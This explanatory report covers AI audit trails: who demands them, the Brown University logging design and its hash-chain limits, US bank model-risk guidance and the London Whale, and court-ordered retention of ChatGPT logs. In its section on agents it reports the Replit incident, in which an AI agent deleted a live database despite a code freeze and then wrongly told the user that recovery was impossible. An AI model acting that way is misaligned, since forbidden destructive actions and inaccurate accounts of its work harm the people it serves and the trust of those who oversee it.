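# Audit trails for AI models in companies: who demands them, what they contain and whether they show safety

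## What an AI audit trail is and who asks for one

An audit trail for an AI system is a time-ordered record that a company keeps of what the system was, what it did and who approved it, so that other people can check it later. The term comes from bookkeeping, where an audit trail lets an accountant trace a figure through a chain of entries back to the receipt. Regulators, insurers, business customers and companies' own boards now ask for such records, both from companies that develop AI and from those that only use it. They mostly want to know whether the system is safe, which the documents and database entries they receive may or may not show.

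A typical request for an audit trail begins with a complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), by the Brown University computer scientists Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, uses an invented case to show how much a bank would have to look up. A customer follows mortgage advice from the bank's chatbot, then learns from the underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications, that the recommended mortgage does not suit someone with that income. The bank now has to say which version of the model gave the advice and who approved that version for use with customers.

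The bank bought a base model for its chatbot from an outside company and, after a risk committee had approved both the model and the training data, trained it further on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Engineers then wrote the standing instructions that the model receives with each question, chose the settings that control how long and how varied its answers are, connected it to the catalogue of current rates, and added filters for inappropriate content. They switched it on for some of the bank's web and mobile users. Any of these parts can change independently. To reconstruct one conversation, investigators need the model version that was live in that channel on that day, the instructions and settings then in force, the groups of users who had access, the approvals behind the release, and any emergency fixes with the names of the people who authorised them.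 According to Ojewale and colleagues, in many companies these facts are spread across engineers' tracking tools, release logs, configuration files and email threads, and are hard to put into one timeline.

Demand for such records has not risen evenly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large national banks, reports that US regulators have replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models. The new version leaves out generative AI (the kind behind the chatbot), and banks can depart from it without supervisory criticism. The EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk AI systems until 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Yet US bank examiners kept asking about AI during the same months.

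### Logs, audit trails and audits

Almost all software already writes logs, but an audit trail also records who approved decisions and why. Its event log is the part that software writes automatically while the system runs. It might show that a request arrived at 14:02, that version 3.1 answered it and that a filter blocked one sentence. Engineers keep logs like this to find faults. They can usually change the format or delete old entries to free up space, and they have no particular reason to note why a manager agreed to a release. Ojewale and colleagues find the same gap in the more elaborate tools that machine-learning teams use to track their experiments. These tools record the data, code and settings of each training run in detail, but often lack any entry for who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

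Suppose the bank's record for one week in March has four entries. On the 3rd, a new version of the model passes its tests. On the 4th, the head of mortgage lending approves it for one in twenty web users. On the 9th, an engineer rewrites the standing instructions, and on the 10th, another engineer opens the chatbot to everyone. Software could log the test run and both engineers' changes automatically, but a person had to write the entry for the 4th. Without that entry, a reader couldn't see that the approval covered neither the new instructions nor the wider release. An audit trail records human decisions and machine events in one sequence, in a form that makes later tampering detectable. The Brown design also has entries for waivers, in which someone permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose.

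Other documents usually accompany the trail. Technical documentation is the written description of a system's purpose, design, data, tests and limits. It explains the system to a newcomer in a way that a list of dated entries can't, but it describes the system at one release and goes out of date when an engineer changes the instructions. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, errors or behaviour under stated conditions. For example, the bank might put 500 mortgage questions to the chatbot and have loan officers mark the answers. An attestation is a signed statement by a named person or firm that something is true, for instance that the bank had the right to train a model on its customers' transcripts. The signature makes someone answerable for the claim but adds no evidence that it is true, and its worth depends on what the signer looked at before signing.

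In an audit, people examine a system, or the records about it, against some standard and reach a conclusion. A company can keep an excellent audit trail that no auditor ever examines, and auditors often have to work without one. Outside researchers and journalists, for example, have exposed discriminatory results in AI systems while seeing very little of the companies' internal records. An auditor working this way can establish that a system treats some people worse than others, but will struggle to find out which decision inside the company led to it.

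Even a good audit trail gives an auditor only the order of events. If a chatbot's instructions changed on Monday and it gave bad advice on Tuesday, the change may be the cause, but someone still has to test whether the old instructions would have produced the same advice. Ojewale and colleagues concede that the bank in their example, even with a full audit trail, still has to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why a customer got unsuitable advice. The trail saves the bank from having to piece together versions, settings and approvals from memory.

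Which records a company keeps depends on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one in its own work. The EU's AI Act makes this distinction, and lawyers elsewhere have adopted the terms. In the mortgage case, the seller of the base model is a provider and the bank is a deployer. But the bank also trained the model further, so it has taken on some of a provider's work and the record-keeping that goes with it.

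### Why they ask

The people who ask for an audit trail cannot inspect the model itself. The seller of the base model normally keeps its workings secret. Access would not settle the matter either, since researchers have found limits both to interpreting the internals of very large models and to learning about them by probing their behaviour. So people ask about the process instead: what the company tested, what it changed and who signed off. This is a reasonable second best, but its weakness is that a careful process can still produce a bad model.

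Regulators oversee many companies, and an examiner cannot retest every model in a bank, so the bank has to provide records of its own work. In June, Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and questioning them about human oversight, vendors and "kill switches". One of these people said that AI comes up in every bank examination. The OCC did not respond to Reuters and the Fed declined to comment, so this account is unconfirmed, but later documents are consistent with it. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". One of the framework's six headings, "Assurance", covers evidence that a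 bank's controls continue to work. The framework does not bind banks, but Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that their umbrella group had published questions for examiners to ask and documents to request.

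Directors answer for what the company does, yet much of what they know about its AI comes from the managers who want to use it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November framework, lists steps that a bank's board and senior managers may take to address this. They may name the accountable executives and an owner for each use, keep a complete inventory of systems, decide who can approve a system at each important stage, and receive information on the most important uses. Directors may also be concerned about their own liability. If the chatbot harms customers, minutes showing that the board asked about safety and got an answer can help the directors' defence, even if the answer was poor. A board concerned mainly with liability could therefore be content with a record of its own diligence.

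There is less evidence about insurers. A company that insures a bank against claims for its mistakes may also have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, and it has little history from which to set a price. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and includes a warning that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. Few companies used generative AI in 2021, so almost any later count would be a huge percentage increase, and an insurer cannot use the figure to predict how large the next claim will be. Without a history of losses, the insurer has to rely on what the applicant can document. After a claim, it needs the same record to work out what happened and whether the policy covers it.

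Business customers ask for audit trails because they may have to answer to their own clients for errors in a system that other companies partly built. In another invented case from Ojewale and colleagues, a supplier trains an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, and a group of hospitals installs it. Months later, the hospitals' patient safety office notices that follow-up on abnormal test results was late in a cluster of cases, many of them with notes the assistant had drafted. The supplier knows what data it trained the assistant on and what it tested, while the hospitals know which clinics used it and whether doctors edited the drafts or just accepted them. Nobody can assign responsibility without both sets of information, and a hospital that didn't secure access to the supplier's information in its contract may have trouble getting it after patients have been harmed. Some customers also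 ask their suppliers for information because regulators question them. The examiners in the Reuters account asked banks about their vendors and about exposure to subcontractors, and a bank can hardly answer without asking its suppliers the same questions.

### Four questions to put to a record

In nearly all these cases, the company that has to answer for the system also writes the record about it. Ojewale and colleagues themselves worry that audit trails move the work of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers and deployers, and that someone then has to decide who may see the logs. A person who receives such a record can ask whether it is authentic and complete, whether its tests measure the harm that matters, and whether the result is good enough for the use in question.

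A record is authentic if the people it names made the entries at the times it gives and nobody has altered them since. It is not authentic if, after the mortgage complaint, a manager adds an approval backdated to March, when nobody gave one. Most of the engineering effort goes into software that can make later alterations detectable. Such software is much less useful against entries that were already false when they were written.

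Completeness is harder to check, because an entry that was never written leaves no trace. The bank's record would be incomplete if it covered every release of the model but engineers changed the chatbot's instructions through a settings page that isn't logged. That record would still pass an integrity check. In the Brown design, such a check establishes that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log", meaning that nobody has removed entries the system recorded. To find events that were never recorded, an investigator needs a second source, such as the customer's own screenshots or the base-model seller's usage records.

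A bank could meet both of these demands and still run a dangerous chatbot if its tests miss the relevant risks. For example, it might test whether the chatbot quotes interest rates correctly but never test whether the mortgage it recommends suits the customer's income. The problem seems to be common. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of over 300 references on AI governance, names evaluations that poorly reflect the risks of real use as one of three main challenges in the field. This is a broad judgement, and the review doesn't estimate how often company tests miss such risks.

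Whether a result is good enough depends on the use. The bank would fail on this count if it set no limit on unsuitable recommendations, found that 4% of the chatbot's were unsuitable, and released the chatbot to every customer. That rate might be tolerable if a loan officer checked each recommendation before the customer saw it. Without that check, if 50,000 customers each act on one recommendation, 2,000 of them get bad advice. The OCC similarly tells its examiners that a simple rule-following program that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Engineers in some other industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. To write one for its chatbot, a bank would first have to decide what rate of unsuitable advice it could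 accept, preferably before it saw the test results.

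## What a trail should contain: the Brown University design

In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues published their design for companies that build products on language models. It lists the events such a company should record, from the choice of a base model to the handling of complaints, and gives a format for storing them. The team also released a small Python library that implements part of the design. They do not report testing the design in a company, and they leave to later research whether auditors would use such records and whether staff would behave differently if the records existed.

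### What to record at each stage

The bank with the mortgage chatbot starts its trail when it chooses a base model. It records the model's exact name and version, how it gets access (through the seller's servers or as a downloaded copy), the licence terms, and the seller's documents it relied on. It also records the intended and excluded uses, who started the project, and who will be responsible for the finished system. The bank will need these details later because it inherits the base model's weaknesses, and the seller may change the model after the bank has tested it. A company that trains base models has to start earlier, with the sources and licences of its training data, the rules for filtering them, and any exception made for a doubtful source.

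The bank then adapts the model by training it further or by changing what surrounds it. If it trains the model, the trail should record the exact version of the training data and who approved its use. If people ranked the model's answers to improve it, the trail should also record where those rankings came from and which later training runs used them. The trail should include version numbers for the standing instructions, the documents the chatbot can look up, the tools it can call and its safety filters, along with the time of each change and the person responsible. Companies could easily neglect to record these changes, since rewriting instructions feels much less like changing the model than retraining it does.

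An evaluation entry records the result, what the bank tested, which questions it used and what weaknesses it knew about when it signed off. A score of 96% means little to a reader who can't see the questions. The approval entry that follows names the person who authorised the release, the use they authorised it for and any conditions. These entries can include a limit on unsuitable advice, but the design doesn't specify what the limit should be.

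At deployment, the bank records which approved version went live, where and when, with what instructions and settings, and for which users. It also lists who can change the system or return it to an earlier version. Ojewale and colleagues want enough detail for a reader to see when a change might account for different results, but not every minor setting.

The next entries cover monitoring: how heavily customers use the chatbot, how often the filters block something, and what repeat tests find. If something goes wrong, the bank records when it noticed, who dealt with it, what evidence they looked at, what they decided and what they still have to do. If the bank releases a new version after an incident, the trail should include the reason for the release, a new evaluation and a new approval. Without these entries, the bank can have a good record of the launch but very little about the version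 customers are using a year later.

### How the entries get in and out

The design has three layers, which the team calls capture, store and use. The capture layer consists of small pieces of software that attach to tools the engineers already use. One piece, in the Python library, adds a few lines to a training script and writes an entry when training starts, when the model has gone through the data once, when it is tested and when someone saves a copy. Another sits in front of the running chatbot and records how long each answer took and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the question and the answer. People enter their own decisions through a text form with fields for a name, a reason, the systems concerned and any restrictions.

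The store layer keeps all of this in one file or database. Software may add entries, but nobody is supposed to change old ones. The use layer lets readers such as auditors check the file for tampering, pull out everything about one deployment between two dates, compare two releases, or export part of the trail as evidence. The company can also log these exports to record who has looked at what.

Every entry has the same core fields: an event number, the time, the system that produced the entry, the actor (a person or a program), the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. It also has a free field for details, the hash of the previous entry, its own hash and an optional signature. An industry can add its own requirements. For high-risk systems, for example, the rules might require an approval entry before any deployment entry, and software could then flag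 a release that lacks one.

The identifiers are the main reason to put approvals, waivers and attestations in the same sequence as the technical events. Committee minutes may record that the bank approved "the new mortgage assistant", which could mean any of several versions. An approval entry includes the model and deployment identifiers, so a reader can check whether the approved version is the one that went live and whether the approval came first. If waivers have end dates, the bank can search for exceptions that have continued past them. An attestation that the bank had the right to use its customers' transcripts can refer to the dataset version and the supporting legal advice. None of this makes the decisions any better. A manager may be required to give a reason for an approval but can still enter only "tests looked fine".

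### A chain of four entries

Suppose the bank prepares version 3.2 of its chatbot in May. Its trail might begin like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters for legibility.

| Entry | Event and actor | Details | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (11 May) | Evaluation, by the test software | Loan officers marked 500 answers from version 3.2 and found 20 unsuitable | GENESIS | a41c |
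| 2 (12 May) | Approval, by the head of mortgage lending | Version 3.2 may go to 5% of web users if a loan officer checks each recommendation first | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 (13 May) | Deployment, by the release software | Version 3.2 is live for 5% of web users with instructions version 7 | 7be0 | d952 |
| 4 (18 May) | Prompt change, by an engineer | Instructions version 8 replace version 7 | d952 | 3f18 |

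The library computes the hashes with SHA-256, a public formula that turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, while a changed comma gives a completely different one. Cryptographers designed the formula so that nobody should be able to find a second text with the same hash. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash before it. If "+" means that the software joins two pieces of text end to end, then:

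hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1 + "GENESIS")

hash 2 = SHA-256(entry 2 + hash 1)

hash 3 = SHA-256(entry 3 + hash 2)

hash 4 = SHA-256(entry 4 + hash 3)

The word "GENESIS" is just a fixed starting value, because the first entry has no predecessor.

In July a customer complains about unsuitable advice, and a manager discovers that no loan officer checked the recommendations. The manager opens the file and deletes the condition from entry 2. When an auditor later runs the library's checking program, it recomputes every hash from the beginning. The hash for entry 1 is still a41c, but the hash for entry 2 is now different, perhaps c60d, and doesn't match the 7be0 stored in the file. The program reports entry 2 as the first mismatch.

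A more careful manager would also replace 7be0 with c60d in entry 2. The mismatch then moves to entry 3, which still has 7be0 as its previous hash. Correcting that changes entry 3's own hash, so it no longer matches the one recorded in entry 4. In either case the auditor can tell that somebody has altered the file and roughly where. The deleted condition can't be recovered from the hashes, so the auditor can restore it only if someone kept a copy.

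### What a plain chain misses

The manager can defeat the check by recomputing all the remaining hashes. There are three in this example, and an ordinary computer could recompute a million in seconds. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can do this, and the new chain will be consistent. A plain chain therefore protects the bank against accidents and against staff who can change an entry but not the whole file. It does not protect a regulator or a customer against the bank, which has the most to gain from a change.

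It also fails if someone deletes the end of the file. Without entry 4, the first three entries still form a correct chain, because entry 3 doesn't refer to entry 4. Replaying a chain with no further protection therefore can't confirm that nobody has "truncated" the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it can. Their checking program reports how many entries it has read, but this helps only an auditor who already knows that there should be four.

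The chain also does not detect events that were never logged. If the engineer's change of 18 May had not been logged, the file would have been identical to the one with its last entry deleted.

Signatures help with the first of these problems. The head of mortgage lending gets a private key, a long secret number that a program uses to compute a signature for entry 2. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can sign an altered text without the private key. The manager can still recompute the hashes but can't forge the signature. But if the bank keeps everybody's private keys on the same server as the trail, whoever controls the server can sign everything again. The head of lending could also sign a second version of the entry that suits them better. Signatures also don't reveal that entries have been deleted from the end of the file, since the remaining entries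 still have valid signatures.

It is safer for the bank to deposit the latest hash with an outsider every evening, such as its auditor, a large customer or a timestamping service. One hash is enough because it depends on every entry so far, and the outsider never has to see the entries. If an outsider has held 3f18 since 18 May, a chain that the manager rewrites in July will end in a different value, and a chain without entry 4 will end in d952. Someone at the bank could still change an entry before that day's deposit. A dishonest bank could also keep two chains and deposit one with its auditor and the other with a customer, which would work until the two compared hashes. The paper mentions both signatures and outside deposits as options for stronger systems, but the library, as the team describes it, has only the plain chain.

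The bank could catch events that nobody logged by stamping every answer with the version of the instructions that produced it. If someone changed the instructions without logging it, answers would be stamped "version 8", but the trail would have no entry for the change to version 8. This works only if the software computes the stamp from the instructions themselves. Otherwise, an engineer could edit the text without updating the version number, and the change would go unnoticed.

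Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete, unaltered trail gives the sequence of events but not their causes. To test whether the new instructions caused the unsuitable advice, the bank could put the customer's questions to the chatbot 200 times with each version of the instructions, since its answers vary between attempts. If 8 of the answers are unsuitable under version 7 and 9 under version 8, the change is probably not to blame. But the bank can run this test only if it has kept the text of both versions and can still use the base model identified in the trail, which the seller may have withdrawn.

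### When the system acts by itself

The mortgage chatbot only gives advice, but an AI agent takes actions with software tools, so its record also has to cover what it did to other systems. A company can't leave that record to the agent, as a well-known failure in July 2025 showed.

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said the agent deleted the live database, which held real data, even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots of messages in which the agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and attributed it to having "panicked".

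Lemkin then asked whether he could get the data back. According to his posts, quoted by LatestLY, the agent replied that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described rollback as covering database changes.

Fortune (2025) reports Lemkin's view that the agent had either made up its message about the rollback or was unaware of the recovery options. It could also have tried a rollback and received an error. The conversation doesn't show which of these happened, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it has checked anything. The word "panicked" is no better as evidence, because the model learned to write from people, and a person would say something like that after deleting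 a database.

A log of the agent's tool calls could show whether its answer was a guess. A tool call is a command that the agent sends to another program, such as an instruction to a database to delete a table. The agent was guessing if the log has no request to the recovery system before the message, but its answer had at least some basis if the log has a request and an error. The log needs to record the exact command, its time, its target and the result that the other system returned. The target was crucial in this case because the same command would have done little harm to a test copy. Replit's *Data recovery*, a page of its current documentation, describes recovery conditions that are outside the agent's view. Customers on every plan can return a development database to a checkpoint. They recover a production database by restoring it to an earlier moment, and the Core plan keeps seven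 days of history. Whether lost data can be recovered therefore depends on which database it was in, the customer's plan and how many days have passed.

The trail should also record what the agent was told, what its access rights allowed, and who granted those rights and when. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and the agent evidently still had the technical access to delete live data. If the trail shows a mismatch like this, the company can fix it before anything happens. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes of this kind. According to Fortune, they included automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent.

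The agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in with its user's password, the database will record that the user deleted the table. The trail should connect each action to a particular agent, its model version, the session, and the person or company it was working for. This becomes harder, and more important, when one agent hands part of a task to another.

All of these entries have to come from software that the agent can't edit, such as the database itself or a gateway through which every tool call passes. Using both is sensible because if an agent writes and runs a short program, the gateway records one command and the database records the 4,000 deletions that followed. The agent's own messages should also stay in the trail, labeled as the agent's output, because they show what the user was told.

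The Brown design partly covers agents. It has an actor field, and it treats the list of tools a model may call as a setting with a version number. It also calls for a company to connect outputs to the decisions they influence. But its event types for a running system include requests, responses, triggered filters and incidents, with none for an individual tool call, so a company with agents would have to add one. Even a perfect record of the deletion would not have prevented it, and a backup saved Lemkin's data. The record can help prevent a deletion if the gateway reads it before acting and refuses to delete live data until it finds an approval from a named person.

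### The cost of keeping it all

Storage is cheap, since ten million entries of a kilobyte each would fit into ten gigabytes. Keeping what people typed is the greater burden, as OpenAI found in a copyright case.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers joined later. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI's chief operating officer called this an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to its users (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're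 responding to The New York Times' data demands*). The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu versions, or to businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose questions and answers OpenAI never stores.

OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users may want to delete their chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Whether or not he is right about their motives, people don't delete chats at random, so the chats that remain may not be representative of the deleted ones.

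The general duty lasted about four and a half months. In October both sides agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts connected with about 90 web domains the publishers had named. Lightcap wrote that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data.

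By then the publishers were also pursuing the logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, which number in the tens of billions according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld orders to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected both this offer and OpenAI's argument about users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that an order for 88 million more followed in March. These dated from before OpenAI had installed a filter against copying protected text. Picking out such a group requires knowing when the filter went live as well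 as having the chat logs, and an audit trail is meant to record that kind of fact.

The two sides still disagree about what OpenAI kept and what it could find. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish the company for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles.

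OpenAI has since used the logs in its own defence. In a brief of 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), it reports that its expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, ten billion conversations would contain some 12,000 cases, so the figure can support either "almost never" or "thousands of times". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the court had yet to rule on the main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful.

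Keeping few records limits what a legal opponent can demand, but it can also leave a company unable to investigate a complaint. The mortgage customer in the Brown example complains months after the conversation, and a bank that deletes everything after 30 days would have no text to examine. If the bank bought its base model under a zero-retention agreement, the seller wouldn't have a copy either.

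Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the trail holds hashes, times, version numbers and redacted summaries, while the full conversations sit in a separate store with tighter access. The bank can then delete a conversation from that store without breaking the chain, which it could not do if the text were part of a hashed entry. After the deletion, the remaining hash can confirm that a transcript the customer has saved is genuine, but only if the text is identical down to the last space. It can't be used to recover a conversation that nobody saved.

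A company should decide how long to keep the full text for each use, subject to any legal minimum, such as the one the EU's AI Act sets for some logs. A bank might reasonably keep mortgage advice for as long as customers can complain about it, and questions about branch opening hours for a week. It should also record in the trail what it decided, who made the decision and why. Otherwise an investigator who later finds a gap can't tell whether the text was deleted routinely or to hide something.

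### A logging standard still in draft

The Brown format is voluntary, so a hospital or bank with five AI suppliers may receive five kinds of log. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is meant to make them more alike. According to its abstract, the standard provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use with a risk management system. A company therefore still has to work out which events matter for its own risks.

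In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached final draft. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still at public enquiry, an earlier stage. The European standard matters more legally, because companies that follow the finished version will be able to presume that they meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. According to the German engineering association VDE, it refers to the international standard and covers, among other things, which events to log and which events deployers need for their own monitoring.

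The listings since then give different publication dates. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's project page, lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a catalogue entry for the European edition, gives June 2027. A supplier that advertises logs "in line with ISO/IEC 24970" at the end of 2026 is probably working from a draft, and a customer should ask which one.

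## Bank supervision in the United States and Canada

Banks kept records like these for their statistical models long before they had chatbots. They use models to decide who gets a loan, to price securities and to estimate how much they could lose, and an error can cost billions of dollars. Supervisors therefore expect a bank to list, test, document and monitor its models, a practice known as model risk management. From 2011 until April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the OCC had detailed guidance on how to do this. The guidance that replaced it is much shorter and leaves out chatbots, although examiners still ask about them.

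### What the 2011 guidance asked for

Bankers know the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) as SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that announced it. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A formula that predicts whether a borrower will default clearly fits this definition, but the mortgage chatbot is a harder case because its output is text. Methods without a numerical output fell outside the definition, though the regulators still wanted banks to control them rigorously.

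A bank was supposed to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry was supposed to give the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks. A bank with 800 models needs such a list to find out which ones depend on the same faulty data.

The documentation had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its assumptions and limits are. A bank can test this by giving the file to an analyst from another department and asking where the model is likely to fail. Documentation is often poor because developers who already know a model well see little value in writing it all down, so the guidance told banks to give them incentives to do it.

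The guidance assigned validation to people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. They examined its design and data, monitored it in use, and compared its estimates with actual results, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 320 do, the validators have to find out why. The model may have left out something important, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once. The guidance also told banks to set limits for acceptable error and rebuild any model whose results consistently fell outside them.

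All of this rested on a principle that the regulators called "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. Such critics need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to make managers act. As evidence of influence, the regulators suggested cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use, because of a validation. If a bank has 60 validation reports and none of them led to a change, either its models are unusually good or its validators have no influence.

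### The London Whale

Less than a year after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that became a standard example of bad practice. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Bruno Iksil, one of its traders in London, held such large positions in credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts) that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

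The office measured its risk partly by value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. At the 95% level, a one-day value at risk of $100 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in twenty, but it doesn't measure how much more. In January 2012 the office was above its limit, and it had a new model that would give a lower figure.

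JPMorgan's internal reviewers approved the new model at the end of that month. They had noticed that staff ran the calculation on spreadsheets and that this made errors more likely. Dolfing (2024), a consultant's case study, quotes the bank's description of the work as "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". The bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation.

The reviewers missed an error in one of the formulas, which Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports had the effect of lowering the value at risk. Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies, describes the mistake. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum:

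intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The intended formula divides the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the actual one divided it by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, every change came out at half its proper size, and the market looked half as volatile as it was. For a rise from 100 to 104, the actual formula gives 2.0% instead of 3.9%.

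*JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the investigation into the trades on the investment site Insider Monkey, reports that the new model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight. The Senate subcommittee that investigated the trades reported a fall from $132 million to $66 million. The bank had changed its whole method at the same time, so the fall cannot all be attributed to the formula. The bank's task force could not establish exactly how much the error lowered the total or when someone had introduced it. A log of changes to the spreadsheet would have shown when the error was introduced. The 2011 guidance asked for such a log for the computer code behind a model.

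The trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. According to Dolfing, JPMorgan also paid $1.02 billion in penalties, including $300 million to the OCC. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the task force blamed the model's errors for masking the losses. The trades caused the losses, and the errors made the positions look safer than they were.

The reviewers had good guidance, which described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk". It told banks to test an old and a revised model against actual results before switching, and to forbid or tightly restrict the use of a model with significant deficiencies. It also warned that people seldom question a result that works to their advantage. The reviewers wrote down a serious weakness but approved the model anyway. The task force found some evidence that they had hurried because the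 office was over its limit, and concluded that they had asked for too little testing against past results.

Such a test would probably have exposed an error of this size. Suppose daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and a model reports half the true value at risk. Losses will then exceed the reported figure on about 21% of days instead of 5%, or on about 51 of 250 trading days instead of 12 or 13. In a month of 20 trading days, the bank should expect about four such losses instead of one. With a correct model, four or more would occur in only about 1.6% of such months.

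A correct figure might not have stopped the traders, though. According to Insider Monkey, another of the bank's risk models showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss, and a key risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". The office also reached about 270% of the permitted level on a separate group of risk limits, and its head, Ina Drew, agreed to raise the limit.

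Forensic Legibility also identifies a problem in letting the office propose a change to the measure that determined whether it was within its limit. The reviewers considered whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to who was asking for it. With almost no extra work, an approval entry in an audit trail could record who proposed the change and whether it brings the proposer back under a limit.

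### The 2026 rewrite

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge, validation and outcomes analysis, but drops much of the detail that an outside reader could check.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
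|---|---|---|
| Documentation | About 300 words; people unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it | 44 words; adequate documentation "helps to support" model risk management |
| Changes to a model's code | Only approved people may make them, and the bank logs every change | No equivalent in the passages on monitoring and controls |
| Inventory | Suggests specific contents, such as restrictions, responsible people and validation dates | Enough information to understand the risks |
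| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | Document the fact and tell users and senior managers | An "urgent business need" can justify it, with attention to limits and controls |

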